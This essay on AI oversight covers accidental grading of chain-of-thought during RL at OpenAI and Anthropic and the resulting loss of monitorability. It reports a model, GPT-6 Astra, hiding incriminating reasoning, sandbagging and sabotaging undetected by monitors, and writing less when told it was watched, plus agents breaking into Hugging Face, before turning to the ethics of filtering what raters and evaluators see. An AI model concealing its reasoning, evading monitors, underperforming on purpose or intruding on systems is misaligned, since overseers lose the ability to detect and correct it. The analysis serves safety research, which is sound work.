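In March 2026, OpenAI referred to its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought. It also promised to report how well its models can control their own reasoning text, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has since disclosed that graders read that model's reasoning during part of its training. OpenAI found the mistake when it scanned past training runs with software it had built to detect this kind of grading.

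*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account of how it accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). Redwood saw an early draft of the account and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information. According to the review, the mistake affected several recent models, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking the faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories (complete records of individual attempts).

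OpenAI checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access did when their instructions were worded differently. OpenAI also measured how well monitors could read the models during the affected stages and found little change. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, all but one with more affected samples than any released model had. None changed the features of the reasoning that OpenAI was looking for.

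Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, and its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The tests are good evidence against a large effect but could easily miss a rare one. For example, a model might mention a wish for power in one of every thousand affected trajectories, and the grader might lower the score only in those cases, which would be about 1.5 in every 100,000 trajectories overall. (The review's own figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to leave out such remarks while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, and OpenAI's general measure wouldn't detect the change.

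Whether so few cases could matter depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It also notes that the comparison of graders couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning caused a disagreement of 1 per cent. On those assumptions, up to 1.5 billion tokens could have been affected. Published experiments on how quickly training damages reasoning mostly use much less training, and they don't measure whether rare admissions disappear.

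If such admissions disappeared, monitors could probably still detect harmful acts from the reasoning that accompanied them. The developer would mainly lose early evidence about the model's aims. Redwood's reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed worrying remarks of this kind at about 3 per cent.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out. The article, published before OpenAI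 disclosed its own incident, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

The larger error should have been easy to find. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98 per cent chance of including at least one, though the person checking must know what to look for. A sample of that size would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the earlier error. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a record and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the grader can probably see the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

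Redwood thinks these accidents did little immediate harm, partly because Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on readable reasoning. One author guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He thinks the models don't separate private reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning. If he is right, hiding the chain of thought from every grader would only partly keep training from shaping it.

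### When reasoning becomes less informative anyway

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced what monitors could learn from reasoning, though it warned that larger runs might. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that monitors learn less from Astra's reasoning than from the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

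Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that it followed them in 60.9 per cent of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can change its reasoning on request could also learn to change it for a grader, so accidentally grading the reasoning may do more damage to later models than to earlier ones.

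Grading is only one possible cause of the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training on text and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

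The filter's benefit is the information that monitors get from reasoning nobody has graded, so it shrinks as reasoning becomes less informative. The drawback is that graders unknowingly reward some bad conduct. Developers would still gain little by letting graders read the reasoning, since that could only add to the pressure for concealment. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote after Astra's release that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

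Developers can also keep more of the information by using more computing. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing in total, which they call a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI now treats the readability of a model's reasoning as something to check before further training or release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes evaluating monitorability during training and before release. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a monitoring system that starts with probes of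 activations, the numbers a model computes internally, and adds AI reviewers, automated investigation and human response. Probes need the same protection as the chain of thought, because a reward based on a probe's output would train the model to change that output.

### An employer who should not look

The economist Andrea Prat described a human version of this problem in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). In his model, a principal employs an agent who wants to appear able. Prat distinguishes observing the agent's decision from observing its consequences, and shows that the principal can do better by committing in advance not to observe the decision.

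For example, an investor might hire advisers to choose between an ordinary investment and an unusual one. Half the advisers are able, but none of them knows whether they are. The ordinary investment is better in 60 per cent of cases. Able advisers always recognise this, and the others recognise it half the time. The unusual investment is better in the other 40 per cent, and both groups recognise this 60 per cent of the time. Advisers who follow their own judgement are therefore right in 69 per cent of all cases.

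If the investor learns only whether each choice turned out well, advisers can best appear able by being right. If she also learns what they chose, wrongly picking the unusual investment shows that an adviser is less able, because able advisers never make that mistake, whereas wrongly picking the ordinary one reveals nothing about ability, because both groups do so equally often. Every adviser will therefore pick the ordinary investment, whatever they think. The investor's success rate falls to 60 per cent, and she can't tell who is able because they all act alike.

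Good's theorem doesn't apply to this investor, because it assumes that looking leaves everything else unchanged. Once the advisers have chosen, she would gain by looking, so a promise not to look may not convince them. A developer can make a firmer commitment by using software to remove the reasoning before the grader sees anything, although the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that the software needs checking.

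The harm is also different. In Prat's model, observation leads to worse decisions, whereas in Baker and colleagues' experiment, grading the reasoning made the model's conduct somewhat better but made its reasoning a much less truthful record of that conduct.

Prat's investor has to give up the information altogether, because advisers who care about their reputation will respond to anything she might learn. A developer can let monitors read what graders can't, because a training update responds only to the reward. But this advantage may not last. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when testers told it that monitors were reading. Such a model resembles Prat's advisers, and hiding its reasoning from the grader would not stop it from reacting to the monitor.

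### Whether human raters should see the reasoning

The argument also applies to human raters whenever developers use their ratings as a reward. If raters see the reasoning behind two answers and mark down the one whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, training will discourage the model from mentioning shortcuts, just as it would with an AI grader. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary users could have the same effect if they see the reasoning, or even a summary of it, before choosing between two answers, because their choices put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Raters who only skim the reasoning would exert less pressure, but they could still do so without intending to.

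A developer could have some people rate answers for training without seeing the reasoning, while others read the reasoning to look for misbehaviour. One person could do both jobs on the same answer if the software locked her rating before showing her the reasoning. The reasoning could still have a small influence on her later ratings, because she might learn to recognise answers that tend to follow suspicious reasoning and start marking them down. That could be useful if she had noticed a real fault in the answers, but harmful if she had only noticed a style.

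This doesn't justify hiding an assistant's reasoning from a rater who is checking another model's work. The DeepMind researchers tested that filter because raters relied too much on the assistant. If nobody trains the assistant on those ratings, they can't affect its reasoning, and whether to hide it depends only on whether raters judge better without it.

The argument for hiding a model's reasoning doesn't justify hiding tool logs from raters or graders either. An agent that plans to skip tests can easily leave the plan out of its reasoning and still skip them. If software outside its control logs which tests ran, the agent can't as easily make the log show tests it skipped. Penalising a run with no tests therefore pushes the agent to run some, whereas it can avoid a penalty for the written plan by writing something else. It might still run a worthless test to fill the log, so graders would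 have to check what the tests covered.

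## How far the comparison with public debate holds

A government that hid evidence from voters because they might misread it would be practising censorship. A developer gives much the same reason for hiding an assistant's verdict from raters, who might follow it when it is wrong, and so does a judge who keeps a defendant's past convictions from a jury. Most people object to the government's filtering and accept the judge's, so it matters whether the developer's is more like the first or the second.

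### Courts that keep evidence from juries

In 1991 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman used the courts to challenge a seemingly obvious principle, that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should give the person deciding it everything relevant that takes almost no effort to provide. The principle concerns only accuracy, and it extends to other people the familiar rule that you should base your own beliefs on all your evidence. Goldman pointed out that judges regularly break it by excluding hearsay, details of past crimes and testimony about the defendant's character, to help the jury reach the truth. This is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting them, for the good of their own beliefs.

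American judges may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value as proof. Dufraimont (2008) calls the common law's approach counterintuitive, because people seem most likely to find the truth when they reason freely from all the available evidence. The orthodox explanation is that jurors are untrained and lack the competence to evaluate evidence.

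Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, offer an explanation based on effort. In their model, processing evidence takes effort, so a judge can exclude one item to make jurors concentrate on another that proves more. Suppose a simple exhibit would lead jurors to the right verdict 70 per cent of the time and a difficult one 80 per cent, and that studying both is no better than studying the difficult one. Jurors treat the effort of studying the simple exhibit as a loss of 2 points of accuracy, and the difficult one as a loss of 15. They will study the simple one, because 70 − 2 = 68 is more than 80 − 15 = 65. If the judge excludes it, they will study the difficult one, which is still better than guessing, and accuracy will rise by ten points.

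It's reasonable for these jurors to rely on the simple exhibit, because looking further would take them effort and a wrong verdict would mostly harm the defendant. A paid rater is in a similar position when an assistant gives her a ready-made verdict. But effort can't fully explain raters' behaviour, because those in the DeepMind experiment still relied too much on the assistant's reasoning when a bonus gave them a reason to check it.

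Courts also exclude some evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They may refuse illegally obtained evidence, however reliable, because admitting it would encourage the police to break the law. Pritchard notes in *Law* that some rules of evidence make a correct decision less likely, and says such safeguards exist to protect innocent people from conviction. A developer who cites the courts to defend a filter therefore has to say which of the courts' reasons applies. The aim of protecting innocent people, for example, doesn't justify hiding an assistant's verdict on a sentence about Marie Curie.

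Keeping information from jurors works only if they don't already know it. According to *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), early English jurors were witnesses who were expected to know the facts already. Modern jurors arrive knowing little and learn the case from what the parties present, so a judge can "blindfold" them. Even then, they can guess at what they aren't told. A juror who hears nothing about a defendant's past may wonder why nobody vouched for his character, just as a rater may guess from the style which company's model wrote an answer.

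American law is far more reluctant to restrict what voters hear than what courts hear. Peters, in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment*, asks how the law can justify tight limits on speech meant to influence courts while giving the highest protection to speech meant to influence politics, when court decisions can matter just as much. He suggests that the courtroom limits might justify similar limits in politics, such as regulating campaign funding, if they help people take a full and fair part in political life. Goldman's argument can also be extended from courts to politics, and its critics mostly object to that extension.

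### When interference might be justified

*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends paternalism well beyond the courtroom. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they can see why others need help but not why they need it themselves. Offering help is therefore not enough, because those who need it will turn it down. For example, doctors who trust their own judgement too much may ignore statistical models that would improve their diagnoses, so a health department could require them to use the models.

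As Croce (2018) sets out this theory in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, an act is epistemically paternalistic if it restricts how someone conducts an inquiry, if the person interfering doesn't consult her about it, and if the purpose is to make her epistemically better off, for instance by giving her more true beliefs. The act is justified only if the person interfering has evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives, and no other kind of reason, such as privacy or welfare, counts against it.

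The word "everyone" makes this a demanding test. Suppose a filter raises accuracy by ten points for 70 per cent of raters and lowers it by five points for the rest. The average gain is 7 − 1.5, or 5.5 points, but the filter still fails the test because it makes 30 per cent of raters less accurate.

A developer might reply that this test doesn't apply, because the filter isn't meant to benefit the raters. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, makes a similar point about judges, whose main motive is to convict the guilty and free the innocent. If false beliefs led jurors to the right verdicts, a judge would have much less reason to correct them. With this reply, the developer avoids the charge of treating raters like children but can no longer defend the filter as being for the raters' own good. The developer has to justify it by what it does for the people who will use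 the system.

Jackson also argues that the definition should refer to consent instead of consultation, since someone who asks permission, is refused and goes ahead anyway is still being paternalistic. On that definition, raters who agree to work with a filtered display are not being treated paternalistically. But Jackson asks what exactly people have to consent to. A rater may know that her screen doesn't show everything without knowing that it leaves out an assistant's verdict.

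Goldman required the person who controls the evidence to be an expert. Croce objects that experts are good at finding the truth in their field, which is a different skill from knowing what will help a particular novice. A developer may know that the Curie sentence is false without knowing how raters will respond to a misleading quotation about it.

### What a censor would have to know

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people find their mistakes by hearing objections, so silencing an opinion removes the means of correcting error. Someone who prevents objections also loses a reason to trust her own view. Mill wrote that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving" an opinion is what entitles us to act on it.

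In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi develops this argument on assumptions that favour the censor as much as possible. She reasons well and without bias, and the public may not. He argues that even then, knowing that something is true doesn't justify her in suppressing evidence against it. Suppose you know that you are meeting a friend at a certain restaurant tonight. That justifies driving there, but not ignoring your messages all day, because people sometimes think they know things that they don't, and a message might reveal a change of plan. A censor in effect stops such messages from reaching anyone.

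She must also be confident that people would draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, and that they would learn little else from it. Weak evidence can still be useful. If a coin has landed heads nine times out of ten and then lands tails, it is still reasonable to think the coin is biased, but with slightly less confidence. Evidence that has no bearing on one claim may also lead a listener to discover that another is true.

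Joshi adds that a censor who is justified at first will not stay justified. Mill used Newton's physics as his example of a theory that people trust because anyone may question it. If censors had banned challenges to it in 1859, Einstein's theory might never have reached us, and we would now have less reason to trust Newton's than Mill's readers did.

Suppose physicists are 95 per cent confident in a theory, and that if it is false, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will publicly refute it. After twenty years of free debate without a refutation, they should be about 99.4 per cent confident. Under censorship, they would see no refutation whether or not the theory was false, so they should stay at 95 per cent. On these assumptions, censorship keeps their confidence from rising but doesn't lower it, although Joshi's argument might suggest that it would.

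The censor's reason for thinking that she is suppressing nothing of value does get weaker. At the start, she had examined all the evidence. After twenty years, the chance that the theory is false and that someone would have refuted it by now is about 4.4 per cent. Joshi's conclusion therefore holds for the decision to keep censoring, even if the censor has no new reason to doubt the theory itself.

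James Fitzjames Stephen, an early critic of Mill, pointed out that someone may suppress an opinion because discussing it is harmful, without claiming that it is false. Mill's answer was that an opinion's usefulness is itself open to dispute. Joshi adds that researchers can't easily run controlled experiments on whole societies to find out which beliefs harm them.

Joshi doesn't oppose every restriction. He thinks censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local, when one party knows far more than the other, or when the subject matters little. For example, a book club that bans discussion of quantum physics doesn't harm physics.

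### Effects on other beliefs

In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), Joshi considers scientists who withhold evidence to get the public to believe something true. He uses a murder mystery to show how this can keep people from learning other truths. Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth killed Green, and wants to convince Peacock. He thinks she is too ready to suspect Green's former wife, Scarlett, so he doesn't mention that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and Green had just discovered that Wadsworth was running an insurance fraud. If she had known about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud.

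Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with pollution from a product that harms people who neither bought nor sold it. To avoid it, Mustard would have to know what Peacock already knows. Scientists addressing the public face the same problem on a larger scale, and political questions also extend beyond their expertise. A climate scientist might win over a conservative by emphasising green jobs, but leave her with the false belief that climate policy involves no sacrifice. To prevent that, the scientist would have to make judgements about economics.

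Spillovers could be beneficial, since hiding one misleading fact might prevent several errors. Joshi replies that people usually interpret evidence well enough that losing it does more harm than good. This is plausible for evidence in general, but less so when a designer hides material because an experiment has shown that raters misread it.

He also suggests a milder remedy, telling people about the misleading evidence and explaining that experts have already taken it into account. People are then still free to look at it. The DeepMind experiment tested something similar on raters, with a display that put a low confidence figure beside the assistant's verdict. Raters did worse with that display than with evidence alone, so a warning isn't always an adequate substitute for a filter.

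Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that courts may withhold evidence but warns against treating them as a model for everything else. He imagines someone in a library who tries to help a reader learn about the Vietnam War by hiding an unreliable book on it. But the reader's interests may change as she reads, perhaps to war photography or the battles her father fought in, and the book might be a good introduction to those. Only she can say what she wants to know next, and whether she would gain more from new information or from thinking about what she has already read. Simpson concludes that people who want to help should usually ask.

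His argument applies to some evaluators more than others. A rater labelling the Curie sentence is answering a question that someone else fixed in advance, and her growing interest in radium doesn't change the right answer. A tester looking for unknown faults in a new model is more like the reader in the library. The courtroom is a poor model for this kind of work, because she doesn't know what she will find, and an apparently irrelevant log may suggest what to try next. When an AI model divided a conversation about gardening into smaller questions for raters, it left out the malicious link because it hadn't recognised what mattered.

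### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls fall between the courtroom and open public debate. The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed them in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to meet, often for a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again. An advisory group that includes people from opposing sides checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.

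Someone still decides what the participants read, but nobody stops them from reading anything else. In his article on spillovers, Joshi suggests that researchers can avoid paternalism by giving the public a representative summary and keeping the rest of the evidence accessible. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as a report that mentions an important finding only in footnote 38. A briefing that participants can challenge in front of opposing experts comes closer to his standard than a jury's evidence does.

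Balance is hard to define. If 95 studies find that a treatment is safe and five find that it isn't, a briefing that gives each side equal space will exaggerate the disagreement, but one that gives the minority 5 per cent of the space may leave out its best argument. The briefing may also leave out an option because every member of the advisory group rejects it, and participants who would have supported that option may never think of it.

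Organisers could test how much the briefing matters by having two advisory groups each write a version and randomly assigning participants to read one or the other. If the two sets of participants reached different conclusions, the result would depend on who wrote the briefing. If they agreed, organisers would have some reason to trust the result, although both advisory groups might have left out the same thing.

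### Where raters are easier to filter than citizens

Citizens have a claim to hear all sides of a public debate because they must live under the laws that result from it. A rater has agreed to answer someone else's question, and after her shift she can read whatever she likes. A developer who leaves a tool log off her screen therefore doesn't deny her anything she is owed as a citizen. This answers an objection based on the rater's rights, but not Mill's argument that everyone loses when errors go uncorrected. The people harmed by a bad rating are mostly the system's users, who didn't agree to the task.

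Developers can also measure a filter's effect. Courts rarely know for certain which defendants were guilty, so they can't easily tell whether a rule of evidence makes verdicts more accurate. If a developer already knows the correct answers for a set of sentences, it can compare two displays using a few thousand ratings. This partly meets Joshi's demands, because the developer doesn't have to guess how raters will interpret the hidden material.

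The test measures accuracy only on the question raters are given. Suppose a tool log shows that the model searched a user's private files while checking the Curie sentence. Hiding the log from a rater might leave her label just as accurate, in which case the test would record no loss. To look for such spillovers, a developer could invite raters to report anything else that worried them, then compare the reports from those who saw the log with those from raters who didn't.

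The effects of a filter on raters are also easier to reverse. The filter affects one judgement at a time, and a developer who notices a fault and has kept the withheld material can show raters the same items again in full and retrain the system. A court usually can't retry someone a jury has acquitted, and a society can't recover twenty years of suppressed debate. But retraining doesn't help users who have already acted on bad advice.

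### Where they are harder to filter

Raters are more like citizens than jurors in that the system they judge adapts to whatever they can't see. Politicians respond to what voters can find out, and a minister whose failures never reach the newspapers has less reason to avoid them. A defendant doesn't go through thousands of trials and adjust his conduct after each one. Joshi's point about the censor's justification therefore applies to filters in training, but over a much shorter time, since a filter that hid nothing important at first may conceal a common fault within days.

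Raters also have difficulty discovering what a filter hides, because they often work alone. People living under censorship can compare experiences, pass around banned books and listen to dissenters. Suppose a display leaves out a crucial quotation in 2 per cent of items, and a rater notices something wrong in one in twenty of those. She will become suspicious once in every thousand items, or about once a week at 25 items an hour, and will probably take it for a glitch. If 200 raters could compare notes, they would have about 200 such cases a week and might well see the pattern.

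Some developers do give raters a way to talk. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that the InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and that Anthropic used a Slack channel for the same purpose. Coyne worries that such a channel dilutes the raters' judgements with the designers' own. A developer could reduce this problem by letting raters discuss faults in the display only after submitting their ratings.

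Like raters, jurors don't know what evidence has been withheld from them, but the lawyers on both sides do. The lawyers have opposing interests, can argue against an exclusion while the jury is out of the room, and can often challenge it on appeal. Raters have no one in this role unless the developer provides someone. Opposed AI debaters could partly fill it, but only if they can see the hidden material and whoever judges the debate can check what they say about it.

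Finally, a slanted judgement in training can reach every user. Suppose raters are choosing between two ways of answering a political question, and a filter raises support for the first from 48 to 52 per cent. If the reward model learns these preferences exactly, the first answer's score goes from 0.08 below the second's to 0.08 above it. Suppose also that the model starts out using both answers equally often and is trained to the optimum with a drift penalty of weight 0.05. It would then use the first answer 17 per cent of the time without the filter and 83 per cent with it.

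Training has turned a four-point shift among raters into a 66-point shift in what users read. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because it reduces random errors but leaves an error that they all share. A wrong verdict in court can be terrible for one defendant, but it doesn't change how a million other cases end. A filter's errors are therefore likely to spread more like a censor's than a judge's.

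### When raters speak for the public

Whether filtering what raters see resembles filtering what voters see also depends on what the raters' judgements are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Each role implies a different test for a filter.

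| Role of the raters | Example from Coyne | What a filter should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Ratings closer to what the designers would have said |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether advice on a medicine's dosage is correct | More correct ratings on items with known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Whether it is offensive to repeat words from a popular song | Ratings that still match the community's views |
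| Authority to decide | Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | A decision that the people represented could accept as their own |

InstructGPT's researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with their own ratings. Those raters clearly weren't a representative body like a parliament. If the researchers had filtered what the raters saw to bring ratings closer to their own views, they would have got a result they could have imposed anyway, only more efficiently. People might still object to a company having so much control over a chatbot, but the filter wouldn't be the source of the problem.

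Evidence about a community's views is easier to spoil. If a developer wants to know whether people find a song lyric offensive, raters who can't see the rest of the song may end up answering a different question. Showing raters more than the public normally sees can also distort the result, because after reading a long history of the disputed word they may no longer think like the people they are supposed to resemble. Deliberative polls are designed to change participants' views in this way, since their purpose is to find out what the public would think after good discussion, a practical approximation of ideal deliberation. A developer has to decide whether it wants the public's current opinion or the one people would reach after discussion before it can tell whether a filter helps.

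The comparison with voters is closest when raters have authority. Coyne doubts that a rater working alone has any, but suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Such a group acts as a "mini-legislature". Most groups of paid raters meet neither condition, so filtering what they see isn't usually like filtering what voters hear.

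If a developer does recruit such a group, whoever controls the information its members receive can control the group's decisions. Suppose 1,001 people vote on how a chatbot should treat a disputed topic, and a slanted briefing raises each member's chance of supporting one option from 48 to 52 per cent. That option's chance of winning a majority rises from about 10 to about 90 per cent. Reporting the split would show how close the vote was, but not that the briefing was slanted.

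Coyne argues that raters can't both exercise independent authority and serve as extensions of the designers, because selecting them for agreement and overruling them when they differ destroys their independence. Filtering what they see to make them agree would have the same effect and be harder to notice. He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which companies claim to have handed over a decision while keeping control of it. A clear example would be a company that chose what a panel read and then announced that the public had decided.

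Even representatives may need some protection from misleading evidence. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to jurors and argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random. A panel deciding whether a chatbot should give strangers advice about drug doses has to consider facts about overdoses as well as the value of open information. Experts could prepare the facts, and organisers could test whether the briefing helps people understand them, before the panel decides how much risk to accept.

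This division of labour follows Coyne's advice to separate the parts of a judgement, but people can disagree about where one part ends and another begins. An expert who reports the number of overdoses but not the number of people who used such advice to avoid one has already influenced the decision. Panel members therefore need to be able to ask for more information, as participants in a deliberative poll can.

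In his election example, Coyne assigns the question to a representative group even though there is a fact about who won, because he thinks that whether to answer is a matter of democratic legitimacy. But if the group decides that the chatbot shouldn't say who won, it restricts what the public hears. Mill's argument would then apply to the chatbot's users, even if nobody had withheld anything from the group.

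### The jury or the public square

A jury is a better model than public debate for raters who answer a fixed factual question. They need enough sound evidence to answer it, and a developer can test whether leaving something out helps them. Mill and Joshi give good reasons to distrust anyone who controls what a whole society may discuss, but those reasons are much weaker as objections to hiding an assistant's verdict on the Curie sentence while showing its quotations.

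Developers who rely on this comparison should also accept the safeguards that courts work under. Courts publish their rules of evidence, let opposing lawyers argue about exclusions, and keep a record that a higher court can examine. Without these safeguards, a judge could largely determine the verdict by choosing what the jury heard. Developers also need to repeat their full-information checks as training changes the system, a safeguard that courts don't need.

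The jury is a worse model for testers looking for unknown faults, because they need to be free to follow unexpected evidence. It is also worse for panels that decide contested questions on the public's behalf. A deliberative poll suits those panels better than a trial or an unorganised public debate. Its organisers can limit the reading to what people have time for, while opposing sides check the selection and participants can still look beyond it.

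## Who may choose the filter, and what evaluators must be told

Judges who exclude evidence normally gain nothing from the verdict, and the organisers of a deliberative poll let opposing sides check the briefing. An AI developer often faces neither restraint. It decides what raters see during training, what auditors may inspect and much of what regulators read, and it makes money if they approve of its system. Its filters may still be good, but it has a reason to prefer filters that favour its system, and it can act on that reason without saying anything false.

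### A test that the developer picks

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must then report the full result to a judge. Their numbers also work for a developer who wants approval for its models. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and neither the developer nor the approver knows which. The approver thinks approving an unsafe model is as bad as rejecting a safe one. She therefore approves a model if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, so without a test she rejects them all.

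The developer picks a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models also pass. Out of 100 models, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe, so 30 of each pass. A model that passes is exactly 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the evaluator approves it.

| Test | Models approved | Unsafe models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The developer's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
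| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The approver reasons correctly and knows that the developer chose the test to win as many approvals as possible. Good's theorem still holds, since she does no worse with the test than without it. But she is right 70 times in 100 either way, so the developer gets all the benefit.

The developer's test could even look strict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under the persuader's best plan, the judge is certain she is right whenever she makes the decision the persuader likes least. Here, that means every model that fails the test is unsafe, so the developer can truthfully advertise that its test has never failed a safe model.

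An approver can get a better test by requiring a higher probability of safety. The largest share of its models that the developer can get approved is the share that are safe divided by the probability she requires. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. If she required 90 per cent, the developer could get only a third of its models approved. About three in every 100 models would be unsafe but approved, and she would decide correctly on the other 97. She would have to keep to that standard even for a model that was 80 per cent likely to be safe, which she would prefer to approve. Writing the standard into law would make this easier.

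Choosing a test includes deciding which version of a model outsiders examine, and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, argues that testing so late could not have caught problems like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development.

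### When selection becomes power

Miller (2022), in *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, asks when a media company that selects people's information has power over what they believe. She calls this power "skewing power". It is greatest when someone gets most of their information on a topic from one source. In her example, Bolivar hates politics and learns about the candidates by visiting his aunt each Election Day. The aunt could easily give him only the best arguments for the candidates she likes, and she has this power even in years when she doesn't use it.

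Raters are often as dependent as Bolivar. The DeepMind raters could search the web for facts about Marie Curie, but private tool logs aren't online. External auditors know more about AI systems than raters do and can compare one company with another, but they rely on a company almost as much as raters do to learn what happens inside its training runs.

Skewing power also depends on how easily the person's beliefs change. Miller notes that people who trust a search engine on simple facts tend to trust it on matters of opinion too. A rater who has found an assistant reliable about dates might similarly trust its summary of the arguments about abortion. An auditor should be harder to sway because her job requires suspicion, but she has a reason to suppress that suspicion if she hopes the developer will hire her again.

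People who choose what information others see have less power over them when their choices are constrained. Miller doesn't count a good record as a constraint, because someone who has been fair so far may still be free to act unfairly. By the same reasoning, a chief executive's promise constrains a company less than a contract or a law does. Miller thinks market pressure on media companies is weak, since their users rarely notice a slant or leave because of it. Raters exert even less market pressure because they aren't customers. Auditors can apply more pressure if they have the right to publish what they find.

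Secrecy makes all of this worse. In one study Miller cites, few of the people shown biased search results noticed the bias. She adds that personalised feeds make a slant harder to detect, because no two people see the same selection. A developer who adjusted what each rater sees to offset that rater's own bias would create the same difficulty, even with good intentions.

Miller argues that people can be in someone's power even if they are able to leave, like a man in a locked room who hasn't seen the key within his reach. A rater can resign or look things up elsewhere, but she has no reason to if she doesn't know that anything is missing. Auditors usually know what they lack and can walk out. But the developer can then hire someone more accommodating, so their leaving protects the public only if they can explain why they left.

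### What disclosure changes

In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip adapts an example from the philosopher Roger White. You arrive at a party of economics professors and find that everyone you ask expects interest rates to rise. You then learn that the hosts asked each professor about this at the door and shot those who didn't expect a rise. The guests' agreement is therefore little or no evidence about interest rates. If you had never learned about the shootings, it would have been reasonable to trust the professors. Worsnip concludes that you must discount selected evidence when you know about the selection, but that the selection alone doesn't create this duty.

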